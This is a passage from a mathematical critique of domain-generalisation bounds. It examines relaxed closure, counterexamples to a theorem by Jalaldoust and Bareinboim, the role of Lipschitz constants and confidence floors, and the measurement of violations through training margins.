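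The earlier paper fixes this with a stopping rule. Jalaldoust and colleagues stop the game only when the adversary's newest target is at most $\tau$ worse for the classifier than the worst target already in the collection. In the example, the difference after round 2 is 2.35 nats, so the game continues. When it stops, the worst-case risk is at most the highest risk over the collection plus $\tau$. Since every collected target is plausible, the learner's highest risk over the collection is at most $V_0$, so the classifier is within $\tau$ of optimal. The exact theorem is sound on this point under this stopping rule.

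### Relaxed closure and the proof of the bound

Definition 3.9 relaxes closure by a distance ε. For every pair of domains and every point $w$ in the support of $s$, the support of $s'$ must contain some $w'$ with $\lVert w' - T_{s\to s'}w\rVert \le \varepsilon$. Let $V_\varepsilon$ be the minimax value over the larger plausible set this allows. Theorem 3.10 supposes heads with Lipschitz constant $L_h$ and confidence floor δ, and its conclusion is

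$$0 \le V_\varepsilon - V_0 \le \frac{L_h}{\delta}\,\varepsilon.$$

The left inequality holds because the larger set contains the smaller one. The proof of the right inequality, in Appendix A.8.1, first takes a target from the relaxed set and moves each transplanted source point to the nearest point of the target's support, at most ε away. According to the proof, this gives a target in the exact set, at a Wasserstein distance of at most ε from the original. The proof then applies the displacement bound from the previous section, with labels unchanged, and finishes by taking the minimum over heads.

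The second step is correct, but the first doesn't do what the proof needs, because snapping moves transplanted source points onto the target's existing support. If that support violates exact closure before the snapping, it still does afterwards. The sensible reading is that each target point instead moves to the nearest transplanted source point. Even then, the proof conflicts with Definition A.6 in two ways that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim don't discuss.

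### Labels after a move

Let $q(w)$ be the target's label probability at $w$, calculated from $A_\star$ and $D$. If a point moves from $w$ to $w'$ and keeps its labels, the new distribution has label probability $q(w)$ at $w'$, but Definition A.6 requires $q(w')$. A target whose points have moved but kept their labels is therefore generally not in the exact set, so the proof has not produced a partner.

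If a partner with the right labels exists, the repair is cheap. Let $L_q$ be the Lipschitz constant of $q$, which is the constant $L_Y$ of the previous section applied to this model. The bound for changed labels, with $\eta = L_q\varepsilon$, then supplies the missing term:

$$V_\varepsilon - V_0 \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{L_h}{\delta} + L_q\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right).$$

The linear form survives with a larger constant. The norm bound $B$ also limits $L_q$. Write $p_u$ for the abduction probabilities and $d_u$ for the deduction probabilities, so that $q=\sum_u p_u d_u$. The derivatives of softmax, as Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, sets them out, form the matrix $\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Multiplying it by the vector of $d_u$ gives entries $p_u(d_u-q)$, which are the derivatives of $q$ with respect to the abduction scores. Their absolute values add up to the average distance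 of the $d_u$ from their mean, which is at most 1/2 for numbers between 0 and 1. The derivatives with respect to the deduction scores are $p_u d_u(1-d_u)$ and add up to at most 1/4. A unit step in $w$ changes either vector of scores by at most $B$ in length, so

$$L_q \le \frac{B}{2}+\frac{B}{4}=\frac{3B}{4}.$$

Nair also proves that softmax itself has Lipschitz constant 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm, whereas many papers assume 1. That result alone would give a bound that grows with the square root of the number of types, so working from the derivatives is better.

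For the running values $L_h=1$, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the paper's bound adds 0.20 nats. With $B=2$, $L_q$ is at most 1.5 and the missing term is at most 0.044, which brings the total to at most 0.244. In the one-coordinate panel example, the label probability changes by at most 0.175 per unit, and the missing term is 0.005. This objection therefore changes the constant slightly but not the conclusion, and is less serious than the next one.

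### Targets without a partner

The transplant is invertible, so under exact closure it matches the support of one source one to one with the support of another, and the two supports must contain the same number of points. If one source has 500 distinct representations and another has 501, no choice of matrices satisfies exact closure. The exact plausible set is then empty, so $V_0$ is a maximum over an empty set and $V_\varepsilon - V_0$ is undefined, although $V_\varepsilon$ may be well defined. PACS, one of the paper's test sets, has 9,991 images in four domains. Since 9,991 is not divisible by four, the domains cannot all be the same size, and exact closure on the images themselves is impossible unless some of them share a representation.

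Equal numbers don't help if the sources contain the same points. If both panels use the same finite list of questions, the transplant still adds 2.77 to every position, so it moves the question with the highest position to one that no question on the list occupies.

This holds for every transplant. Because $A_s^\top L = A_{s'}^\top L$, repeated applications of $T_{s\to s'}$ move a point by the same vector each time. A one-to-one map of a finite set onto itself must eventually return every point to where it started, so the vector must be zero at every point of the support. The two domains therefore have identical abduction scores and label probabilities there.

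So if two sources have the same finite support, exact closure is possible only if their label rules agree at every point. This excludes the paper's own leading examples:

- Its panels share one library of questions and differ in who answers, so their label probabilities differ. Relaxed closure doesn't rescue the bound here, because in the one-coordinate version ε would have to be at least 2.77. The bound would then add 55 nats, and no head with this confidence floor can have a loss above 3.0. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim built a dataset of this kind and concluded, from finding a suitable $L$, that the closure assumption can hold there. But finding $L$ settles only the matrix equations and not the matching of supports, and the closure penalty they measured stayed far from zero.
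- In Colored MNIST, every image can appear in either colour in every domain, so the domains have the same support. The 80% and 90% domains have different label rules, so no transplant relates them exactly. The colour swap used earlier to illustrate closure is not a transplant either, since swapping twice restores the image.

The exact theorem assumes infinite data and concerns the full supports, so it doesn't depend on whether the samples coincide. In the actual datasets they don't, because each image is in only one domain.

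The bound can also fail when $V_0$ exists. One example has a single source and a target with the same support, so exact closure allows only the source's own label rule. Points belong to one of two types, labelled yes 95% and 5% of the time respectively. Each point has a horizontal position, which is the log-odds of the first type in the source, and a height between 0 and 1. In a candidate target, the log-odds of the first type are the position minus five times the height. The transplant from source to target then moves each point right by five times its height.

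The example has 542 points in a long, low arch, with heights that rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 in equal steps. They are spaced so that the transplant carries each point to within 0.01 of its right-hand neighbour and the reverse transplant carries it to within 0.01 of its left-hand neighbour. The two end points have height zero and do not move. Relaxed closure with ε = 0.01 therefore admits this target, in which every point has roughly the label probability of its left-hand neighbour in the source.

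That hardly matters along most of the arch, but it does at the two points at the top, which have positions −2.5 and 2.5. Their label probabilities in the source are 0.118 and 0.882. In the candidate target, the right-hand point's probability falls from 0.882 to 0.118. The relaxed set also contains the source's rule, so a classifier has to allow for both probabilities at that point, and the lowest worst-case risk it can guarantee there is 0.693 nats. Under exact closure, the source's rule is itself an allowed head, and its worst risk is 0.363.

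The minimax value thus rises by 0.330 nats, but Theorem 3.10 bounds the rise at 0.20. A longer arch with smaller steps can make ε arbitrarily small while the rise stays at 0.330. With about 5,400 points, for example, ε is 0.001 and the bound is 0.02. For any fixed arch, the rise vanishes once ε is small enough, but no bound of the form $C\varepsilon$, with $C$ depending only on $L_h$ and δ, holds for every arch. The example is artificial, and nothing suggests that real representations form arches, but it shows that the theorem is false as stated.

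The norm bound can have a similar effect. If two supports can be matched exactly only by matrices with norms slightly above $B$, the exact set excludes that matching, but a small ε may admit it with matrices that satisfy the bound. The newly admitted target can have quite different labels.

Jumps like this are familiar in robust optimisation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) gives an inventory example in which the best order quantity for a product jumps from 0 to about 1/2 as a parameter κ of the data goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, and the optimal value jumps too.

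### Hypotheses that repair the theorem

Three changes give every relaxed target a partner:

- The sources satisfy closure exactly among themselves, for every choice of matrices that the relaxed set allows. Only closure between the sources and the target is approximate.
- Candidate targets are distributions over representations, and their supports may vary. They need not share the real target's support or correspond to inputs that exist.
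- The displacement is a distance in the target's own representation space, so that every target point lies within ε of a transplanted source point.

Under these hypotheses, we keep the relaxed target's matrices, move each of its points to the nearest transplanted source point, and assign labels there by $q$. If a transplanted point receives no probability, we give it a tiny amount, which has a negligible effect on the risk because the floor bounds the loss. Exact closure among the sources means that they all transplant to the same set of points, so the result satisfies every condition of the exact set. The bound with the $L_q$ term then follows. In the arch example, the exact set now contains the transplanted arch with its own labels, so $V_0$ is already 0.693 and the value does not jump.

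The constant depends on the assumption about distance. Definition 3.9 compares a target point with the sources only after transplanting it into a source. Transplanting the gap back can stretch it by a factor as large as the norm of the transplant, which may reach $1+2B^2$, or 9 for $B=2$. With a norm of 9, a displacement of 0.01 would add 2.2 nats.

Exact closure among the sources is hard to satisfy. It fails when sources differ in size, or when they share their inputs but not their label rules, so the repaired theorem, though correct, seldom applies to real data.

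Another repair is to assume the pairing directly. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (2024) collects stability results for robust problems over two sets of distributions. It assumes that both problems have solutions and finite optimal values, then bounds the difference in worst-case risk by the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which is the greatest distance from a member of either set to the other set. This argument has no gap because it uses the distance between sets of distributions, whereas Definition 3.9 uses the distance between support points. In the arch example, the support points are 0.01 apart but the distance between the sets is large. Nobody has a general way to calculate the distance between the sets from the distance between support points.

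When the exact set is empty, a better baseline is the smallest violation $\varepsilon_0$ at which some target is plausible. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* takes a comparable approach to a problem defined on the intersection of several sets of distributions, which is meaningful only if the sets overlap. It makes the sets large enough to contain a common average of the sources. Theorem 3.10 does not establish how fast $V_\varepsilon$ rises above $V_{\varepsilon_0}$, because its partner must satisfy closure exactly.

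### What the theorem leaves exact

Theorem 3.10 relaxes closure alone. The matrices must still reproduce the sources' label probabilities exactly, and deduction must be identical in every domain.

Invariant deduction can easily fail when the types are too coarse. Suppose the consequentialists include a strict group, of whom 95% say yes, and a moderate group, of whom 75% do. If three quarters of the consequentialists on one panel are strict, 90% of its consequentialists say yes. If a quarter are strict on another panel, 80% do. Each group says yes at the same rate on both panels, yet the deduction map differs by η = 0.10. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge this and therefore assume invariance for the coarse types directly. They also expect invariance to fail partly on PACS, where drawing style affects what a picture seems to show.

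If each deduction probability changes by at most η, so does $q$, because $q$ is a weighted average of them. That would add $\eta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$ to the bound, or 0.29 nats for η = 0.10, which is more than the theorem allows for a displacement of 0.01. But adding this term again requires a partner, here with a single $D$ that fits all the sources exactly, and such a partner may not exist.

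The linear readouts are approximate even in favourable conditions. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested them on a dataset designed to have invariant deduction, made up of 42,000 answers that a language model gave to 680 moral questions while prompted with assigned values. The product of the fitted abduction and deduction maps had a log loss 0.045 to 0.056 nats higher than that of an ordinary logistic regression from question to answer. They note in the appendix that such errors carry through its identities linearly, but they give no constant. A gap of 0.05 nats is a quarter of what the theorem adds for ε = 0.01.

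### Finite samples

Proposition 3.11, which the paper labels informal, concerns the classifier $\hat h$ trained on $n$ examples from each source. With the symbols changed to avoid clashes, it gives

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_0} R_P(\hat h) \le V_0 + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln M(\rho)+\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}} + e_{\text{opt}} + e_{\text{clos}} + \rho$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Here $M(\rho)$ is the number of balls of radius ρ needed to cover the set of allowed matrices, $e_{\text{opt}}$ is the loss from imperfect searches, and $e_{\text{clos}}$ is the closure penalty between the sources at the end of training. Four times as much data halves the square root and leaves the other terms as they are. The paper doesn't calculate $C$, so the proposition gives a rate of improvement but no guaranteed risk for any particular $n$.

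The original uses δ for both the failure probability α and the confidence floor, and $C$ depends on the floor through $1/\delta$. Under a literal reading, requiring 99.9% confidence would lower the floor to 0.001 and raise $L_h/\delta$ from 20 to 1,000. The two quantities are unrelated and need separate symbols.

The proposition adds the closure term, a distance in representation space, directly to a risk in nats, so the units don't match. According to the proof sketch, this term comes from the same coupling argument as Theorem 3.10, so the factor $L_h/\delta$ belongs in front of it, together with the label term. For a residual of 0.01, the proposition as printed adds 0.01 nats, while the corrected version adds at least 0.20. Even with the factor restored, the residual measures only how well the sources match each other. The proposition still assumes exact closure for the target, so a small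 $e_{\text{clos}}$ gives no guarantee for a target that violates closure.

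## How the Lipschitz constant and the confidence floor set the size of the bound

The displacement bound adds $L_h\varepsilon/\delta$ nats to the guaranteed risk, and in the running example the multiplier $L_h/\delta$ is 20. The factor $1/\delta$ is the slope of cross-entropy at the confidence floor, so the bound assumes that the true label's probability changes fastest where it is almost zero, which is not the case for ordinary heads.

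### Steepness in log-odds

Most heads compute a *logit* $z(w)$, the log-odds of label 1, and then turn it into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1/4 when $p=0.5$ and falls to 0.0475 at $p=0.05$. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects earlier work that gave it as 1. If the logit is linear and has Lipschitz constant $L_z$, then $L_h = L_z/4$, so $L_h=1$ in the running example corresponds to $L_z=4$.

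Now follow the loss on an example with label 1. Its slope with respect to the probability has size $1/p$, and the probability's slope with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$. The product is $1-p$, which never exceeds 1, and by symmetry the same limit holds for label 0. The steepness of the logarithm and the flatness of the sigmoid cancel, which gives

$$R_P(h)\le R_Q(h)+L_z\,\varepsilon$$

with no floor at all. A displacement of 0.01 costs 0.04 nats instead of 0.20.

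This improvement isn't available for every head that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's theorem covers. Their class allows a probability to fall at the full rate $L_h$ down to the floor, where the slope of the logit can be as large as $L_h/(\delta(1-\delta))$, about 21 here. But in their experiments the head is a single linear layer on a frozen representation. With two classes, $L_z$ is then the length of the difference between their weight vectors, so they could have used the smaller multiplier.

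Displacement can raise the loss by even less than $L_z\varepsilon$. Suppose the head gives exactly the right label probability at every point of $Q$, and the displacement of a point doesn't depend on its label. The loss then rises on one label and falls on the other, and to first order the two changes cancel. The remaining increase is at most $(L_z\varepsilon)^2/8$, or 0.0002 nats in the running example. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar quadratic result for a method that combines source classifiers. The combined classifier's excess risk over the best rule for the target grows with the square of the error in its parameters. The paper imposes no explicit floor, but it bounds the features and the weights, and therefore the logits.

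Their method weights the source classifiers using unlabelled target inputs, which are not allowed in domain generalisation as defined here. A minimax head isn't guaranteed the quadratic rate either, because it compromises between several plausible targets. It therefore usually gives wrong probabilities on at least some of them, which brings back the first-order term.

### Changed labels still need a floor

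Smoothness of the logit $z$ doesn't limit the effect of a change in the label rule. If the probability of label 1 at some point changes by η, the expected loss there changes by $\eta\,|z|$, however slowly $z$ varies nearby. With a logit of 20, an η of 0.05 can increase the expected loss by one nat, and the increase can be arbitrarily large unless the logits are bounded.

A confidence floor supplies that limit, because it keeps $|z|$ below $\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. This number grows slowly as the floor falls. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it from 2.94 to 6.91, while $1/\delta$ goes from 20 to 1,000. Clipping the logit enforces the floor without increasing $L_z$, so the two bounds combine into

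$$R_P(h)\le R_Q(h)+L_z\,\varepsilon+\eta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the guarantee in the running example is now 0.49 nats, where the earlier version gave 0.65.

A Lipschitz head on a bounded representation space automatically has a confidence floor. If the logit $z$ is zero at some point and every other point is within $r$ of it, then $|z|$ is at most $L_z r$, where $L_z$ is the logit's Lipschitz constant. With $L_z=4$, a radius of 0.74 gives about the same limit on $|z|$ as a floor of δ = 0.05.

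### When the bound becomes vacuous

With a floor of δ, the loss on any label lies between $-\ln(1-\delta)$ and $-\ln\delta$. No displacement, however large, can raise a classifier's risk by more than the difference, $\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. The probability-based bound is therefore vacuous once

$$\varepsilon>\frac{\delta}{L_h}\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

A bound on the minimax value becomes vacuous much sooner. If the class includes the constant head that outputs 1/2, the minimax value never exceeds 0.693 nats, so any bound that adds more than 0.393 to an exact value of 0.30 is vacuous. The table gives these thresholds for $L_h=1$ and $L_z=4$, with the exact minimax value held at 0.30.

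| Floor δ | Largest possible rise in loss (nats) | ε where $L_h\varepsilon/\delta$ equals that rise | ε where $L_z\varepsilon$ equals that rise | ε where $0.30+L_h\varepsilon/\delta$ reaches 0.693 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.046 | 1.15 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.147 | 0.74 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.220 | 0.55 | 0.039 |

Under the logit bound, the guarantee rises from 0.30 to 0.693 at ε = 0.098, regardless of the confidence floor δ. At δ = 0.05, the logit bound therefore tolerates about five times as much displacement as the bound that depends on the floor.

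Part of the problem with the probability-based bound is that it replaces a logarithm with a straight line. If the true label's probability falls by at most $L_h\varepsilon$ and ends no lower than δ, the loss rises by at most

$$\ln\left(1+\frac{L_h\varepsilon}{\delta}\right).$$

At ε = 0.147 and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic bound is 1.37 nats, less than half of the 2.94 that the linear bound gives. It reaches 2.94 only when the displacement is large enough to move the head's output across its whole range, from 0.95 to 0.05. Because the logarithm is concave, the bound remains valid when ε is an average distance. It needs no new assumption, and the only reason to prefer the linear bound is simplicity. But the gain is slight for small displacements. The displacement at which the guarantee reaches 0.693 rises only from 0.020 to 0.024.

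### The price of a floor and the square-root rate

So far a high floor looks like a free benefit. But a floor stops the classifier from being confident when it is right. If a head would have given the true label probability 1, clipping to $1-\delta$ raises its loss from zero to $-\ln(1-\delta)$, and no example can lose more than that. The price is about δ when δ is small, for instance 0.051 nats at δ = 0.05. (The 0.30 in the running example already includes it, because 0.30 is the minimax value among heads with that floor.)

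If the designers start from a head without a floor and choose δ themselves, the total they add to its risk is at most

$$-\ln(1-\delta)+\frac{L_h\varepsilon}{\delta}\approx\delta+\frac{L_h\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\delta=\sqrt{L_h\varepsilon}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{L_h\varepsilon}$. For $L_h\varepsilon=0.01$, the best floor $\delta$ is about 0.1 and the total is 0.21 nats. Lowering the floor to 0.05 raises the total to 0.25 nats, and lowering it to 0.01 raises the total to 1.01 nats.

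How gracefully the guarantee degrades depends on whether the floor is fixed or chosen for each displacement ε. With a fixed floor, one part of the added risk is proportional to ε, and another part remains even when ε is zero. With the best floor for each ε, the added risk vanishes as ε does, but only in proportion to √ε, so reducing ε a hundredfold reduces the added risk tenfold.

The best floor depends on ε, which the designers don't know, but a moderate mistake in choosing it adds little to the total. If they choose δ = 0.1 and $L_h\varepsilon$ turns out to be 0.04, the total is 0.51 nats, compared with 0.42 for the best floor.

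The square root comes from controlling the head only through its probabilities. With the logit bound, displacement calls for no floor and the rate is linear again. A floor is then worth having only because of label changes, and the trade-off is between $-\ln(1-\delta)$ and $\eta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = η exactly, and the total becomes

$$-\eta\ln\eta-(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta),$$

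the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η. For η = 0.05 this is 0.199 nats. No classifier can improve on it in the worst case. If labels are certain in the exact domain and the target flips 5% of them at random, even the best predictor has a risk of 0.199 there. The floor of 0.05 in the running example is thus the right one for a label-rule change of 0.05, though it is too low for a displacement of 0.01 if one insists on the probability-based bound.

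### Why neither ε nor the Lipschitz constant means anything alone

Multiplying every representation by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, but it raises the closure error ε from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowers the head's Lipschitz constant $L_h$ from 1 to 0.1. Only their product stays the same. Reporting that a representation satisfies closure to within 0.01 is therefore uninformative unless the head's constant is given on the same scale. The simplest remedy is to report $L_z\varepsilon$, the largest change in log-odds that the displacement can cause.

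Even the product depends on the choice of distance. A linear head's logit changes only with movement along its weight vector, yet ε counts movement in every direction. If a displacement of 0.01 makes an angle of 60° with the weight vector, the logit changes by 0.02, half of the worst case. ResNet-50, an image network that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use, produces representations with 2,048 coordinates, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given weight vector. A typical random displacement of length 0.01 would change the logit by about 0.001. A real shift between hospitals may not be random, but where the head is fixed, measuring the displacement directly in logits excludes movement that doesn't affect the head's output.

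*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) repeats the observation that dividing a classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a classifier with constant 1. The predicted labels, and therefore the error rate, stay the same, but the probabilities change. For example, dividing a logit of 4 by 4 lowers the predicted probability from 0.98 to 0.73 and raises the loss on a correct prediction from 0.02 to 0.31 nats. Reducing the Lipschitz constant this way therefore improves one term of the guarantee but worsens the other.

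### From nats to errors

Dividing the guaranteed risk by 0.693 gives an upper bound on the error rate, which is what people who use a classifier usually want to know. This bound is loose because it attributes all the added risk to new errors, but a displacement creates new errors only among examples close to the decision boundary.

Suppose each point moves by at most ε and keeps its label. The head can misclassify a moved example only if it gives the true label a probability of at most $1/2+L_h\varepsilon$ at the matching point in $Q$. The error rate in $P$ is therefore at most the error rate in $Q$ plus the fraction of $Q$'s examples that the head classifies correctly with a probability between $1/2$ and $1/2+L_h\varepsilon$. In the running example, these are the correct predictions made with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.51. If they make up 1% of the examples, the error rate rises by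 at most one percentage point, regardless of the confidence floor. A change in the label rule adds at most η to the error rate.

Luo and colleagues give the corresponding condition for a single prediction. With several classes, the prediction cannot change if the displacement is smaller than the gap between the two highest scores divided by the product of $\sqrt2$ and the Lipschitz constant of the scores. With a single logit, it cannot change if the displacement is smaller than $|z|/L_z$. A prediction made with confidence 0.9 has a logit of 2.20, so with $L_z=4$ no displacement below 0.55 can change it.

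An exact guarantee on risk limits how many examples can lie near the boundary, though it doesn't give the actual number. An example whose true label has a probability of at most 0.51 has a loss of at least 0.673 nats, so when the risk is at most 0.30, such examples make up at most 45% of the total. The table compares the resulting guarantees for ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05.

| How the bound treats displacement | Guaranteed error rate |
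|---|---|
| Adds $L_h\varepsilon/\delta$ to the risk, then converts | 93% |
| Adds $L_z\varepsilon$ to the risk, then converts | 70% |
| Counts examples near the boundary, then adds η | 50% |

All three figures are poor, and even the best is no better than tossing a coin. This is mostly because of the conversion from log loss to errors. Designers who care about errors would do better to prove the exact guarantee directly for errors and near-errors. If at most 12% of the examples in any exact target had a true-label probability of 0.51 or less, the same argument would guarantee an error rate of at most 17%.

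Counting the examples near the boundary bounds the error only if there is also a limit on how far each example moves. If only the average distance is limited to ε, up to a fraction $\varepsilon/t$ of the examples can move further than $t$. With ε = 0.01 and $t=0.1$, up to 10% of the examples could become errors without starting near the boundary.

### Computing a network's Lipschitz constant

For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant is the *spectral norm* of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Power iteration estimates this quickly by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so it can serve as an upper bound only once it has converged. For a head with several classes, the loss changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the spectral norm per unit of displacement. The vector of probabilities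 changes by at most half the spectral norm per unit, because Nair showed that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. Nair also perturbed the attention scores of vision transformers with up to 632 million parameters and found that the measured ratios of output change to input change stayed below 1/2.

The Lipschitz constant is much harder to compute for deep networks. Luo and colleagues review proofs that computing it exactly is NP-hard and that, under a standard complexity assumption, even approximating it is intractable. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' spectral norms. This is a valid upper bound when the activation functions have constants of at most 1, but it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. If the layers' directions were random and independent, the product for a network of $k$ layers would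 be too large by a factor of roughly $\pi^{k-1}$, which is about 30,000 for ten layers. Trained layers are not independent, so this factor only indicates how fast the error can compound.

Tighter methods analyse the layers jointly. LipSDP solves a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, and often gives tight bounds, but the computation it needs grows quickly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE gets nearly the same bounds while scaling to deeper networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares such methods on small random networks with five inputs and two outputs, with a limit of ten minutes per run. One method that corrects the product for misaligned layers produced no bound even for some five-layer networks, and another failed at twenty layers. The fastest variants of ECLipsE finished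 almost instantly.

A *local* constant, which holds only near particular inputs, can be far smaller than a global one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) finds the product bound impractically loose for ResNet-110, a deep image network, compared with local estimates. Those estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds on the true local constant, so they cannot be used in a theorem. In domain generalisation, a local bound must also hold near the target's points, which the designers have never seen, so they would have to certify a region large enough to contain every plausible target.

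A transformer may have no finite Lipschitz constant. Standard self-attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, has no global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity grows without limit as the size of the input increases.

The designers can avoid all of this if the head is linear and ε is a distance in representation space, as in the theorem on approximate closure. $L_z$ then takes a fraction of a second to compute. But the designers must state how far the target's *representations* may move, which is harder to judge than how far a blood analyser's readings may drift. If they state the drift in inputs instead, they also need the Lipschitz constant of the representation network, and the bound is as loose as before.

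### Enforcing a small constant

Instead of estimating a constant after training, one can limit it during training. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, or capping the factors by which it stretches vectors, keeps the product bound below a chosen value. Newhouse and colleagues did this for networks that classify small images from CIFAR-10. Two networks were both about 45% accurate, but the one with constrained weights had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the ordinary one 7,618.8. If those were bounds on $L_z$ in the units of the running example, a displacement of 0.01 would increase the loss by at most 0.15 nats for the first network and 76 for the second. The constrained network gave the correct class a lower probability on clean images, but that probability fell more slowly as the researchers perturbed the images.

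Results at larger scale are discouraging. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict internet text. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39% for the unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$, which makes a guarantee vacuous at any measurable displacement. The model with this bound seems far less sensitive than the bound allows. Its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline, and Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound may be loose. The $10^{264}$ figure is therefore evidence about the bounding method at least as much as about the network.

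Adding a penalty for steepness to the training loss is easier than constraining the weights, but it doesn't guarantee the requested constant. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), the requested constant was 0.032, and the average stretch between sampled neighbouring points was close to this target on MNIST but 2.5 times the target on CIFAR-10. The true constant must be at least as large as any sampled average, so on CIFAR-10 it was at least 2.5 times the requested one. Putting the requested constant into the displacement bound would therefore understate the added risk by at least that factor.

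### Smooth representations and unseen domains

Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, argued that invariance across sources is not enough unless the representation is also smooth. In their example, one source covers the numbers from 0 to 2 and the other covers 3 to 5. A representation that cuts the second range at 4 and rearranges the pieces can make the sources match perfectly, with no errors on either, but the cut creates a jump at 4. If a target differs from the second source by a total variation of $t$ within each class, a fraction $t$ of its examples can land on the wrong side, giving an error rate of $t$.

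Their theorem concerns the error rate averaged equally over classes, and allows the representation to be random. It bounds this rate in the target by the average rate in the sources plus

$$\kappa+\alpha\,t.$$

Here κ is the largest total variation between the sources' representations of the same class, and $t$ now measures the distance, in input space, from the target to its nearest source for each class. The coefficient α is the largest total variation between the representations of any two inputs. If the representation is a fixed function plus Gaussian noise, a small Lipschitz constant makes α small. (The published formula also divides by the number of dimensions, which can't be right for Euclidean distances. Two such Gaussians whose means are four standard deviations apart have a total variation of 0.95 in any dimension, but in 100 dimensions the formula gives an upper bound of 0.20.)

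The theorem supports smoothing less than it first appears to. In an ordinary network, which adds no noise, α is 1 whenever two inputs have different representations, however smooth the network is. With noise, α also limits how well any classifier can separate two classes, since the average error rate is at least $(1-\alpha)/2$. Suppose a sharp representation (α = 1) separates the sources perfectly and $t=0.30$. Leaving κ aside, the bound is 0.30. Smoothing until α = 0.8 reduces the last term to 0.24 but forces a source error of at least 0.10, so the bound rises to at least 0.34. For perfectly separable classes, smoothing can't improve the bound unless $t$ exceeds 1/2. Noisy labels allow more smoothing before this lower limit on the error matters. In Colored MNIST, even the shape classifier errs 25% of the time, and the limit exceeds that rate only when α is below 0.5. Shui and colleagues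 acknowledge that too much smoothing destroys useful information, but they don't work out how soon this happens.

They mix inputs from the different sources at random and penalise the steepness of the representation at the mixed points. They report that this improved several existing invariance methods. The improvement may well be real, but the theorem is a weak explanation for it, and they themselves compare the mixed points to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the data. The penalty also has the scaling problem described above, because a network can shrink its representation tenfold and enlarge the head's weights tenfold, which cuts the penalty by a factor of ten without changing any prediction. Training has to limit the product of the two constants to make the classifier less sensitive to a shift in its inputs.

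## Violations measured through training penalties and constraints

The bounds so far take the displacement ε and the label-rule change η as given. Training methods usually penalise or constrain a different quantity, and several papers use that quantity as the measure of violation in a bound. Judging such a bound requires knowing which risk it limits and how fast the quantity grows as the domains become more different.

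### A margin on changes in prediction

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, assume that every domain is a copy of one reference distribution, altered by a transformation $G_e$ that leaves the labels alone. If none of these transformations changes a classifier's predictions, its risk is the same in every domain. The worst-case problem then reduces to minimising the risk on the reference distribution, $R_0$, over classifiers with this property. Exact invariance is hard to enforce in a network, so they allow an average change of up to a margin γ:

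$$v(\gamma)=\min_f R_0(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,d\big(f(X),f(G_e(X))\big)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. If $v$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $|v(\gamma)-v(0)|\le L\gamma$. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that $v$ need not have one. When strong duality holds, meaning that charging a price for breaking the constraints gives the same optimum as enforcing them, $L$ is the sum of the optimal prices. These prices are the *dual variables*. Each one is the rate at which the lowest risk falls as its constraint loosens.

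Colored MNIST gives a problem small enough to solve by hand. Take the 90% domain as the reference, a colour swap as the only transformation, and a classifier that sees only colour and gives probability $p$ to the label the colour indicates. A swap changes the probability of label 1 from $p$ to $1-p$ or the reverse, so with absolute differences the constraint is $|2p-1|\le\gamma$. Without a constraint the best $p$ is 0.9. For any γ up to 0.8, the best allowed value is therefore $p=(1+\gamma)/2$, and

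$$v(\gamma)=0.693-0.9\ln(1+\gamma)-0.1\ln(1-\gamma).$$

At γ = 0 this falls at a rate of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Because $v$ is convex, it falls by at most 0.8γ.

| Margin γ | $p$ | Lowest value the bound allows | Reference risk (90% domain) | Target risk (10% domain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.613 | 0.618 | 0.778 |
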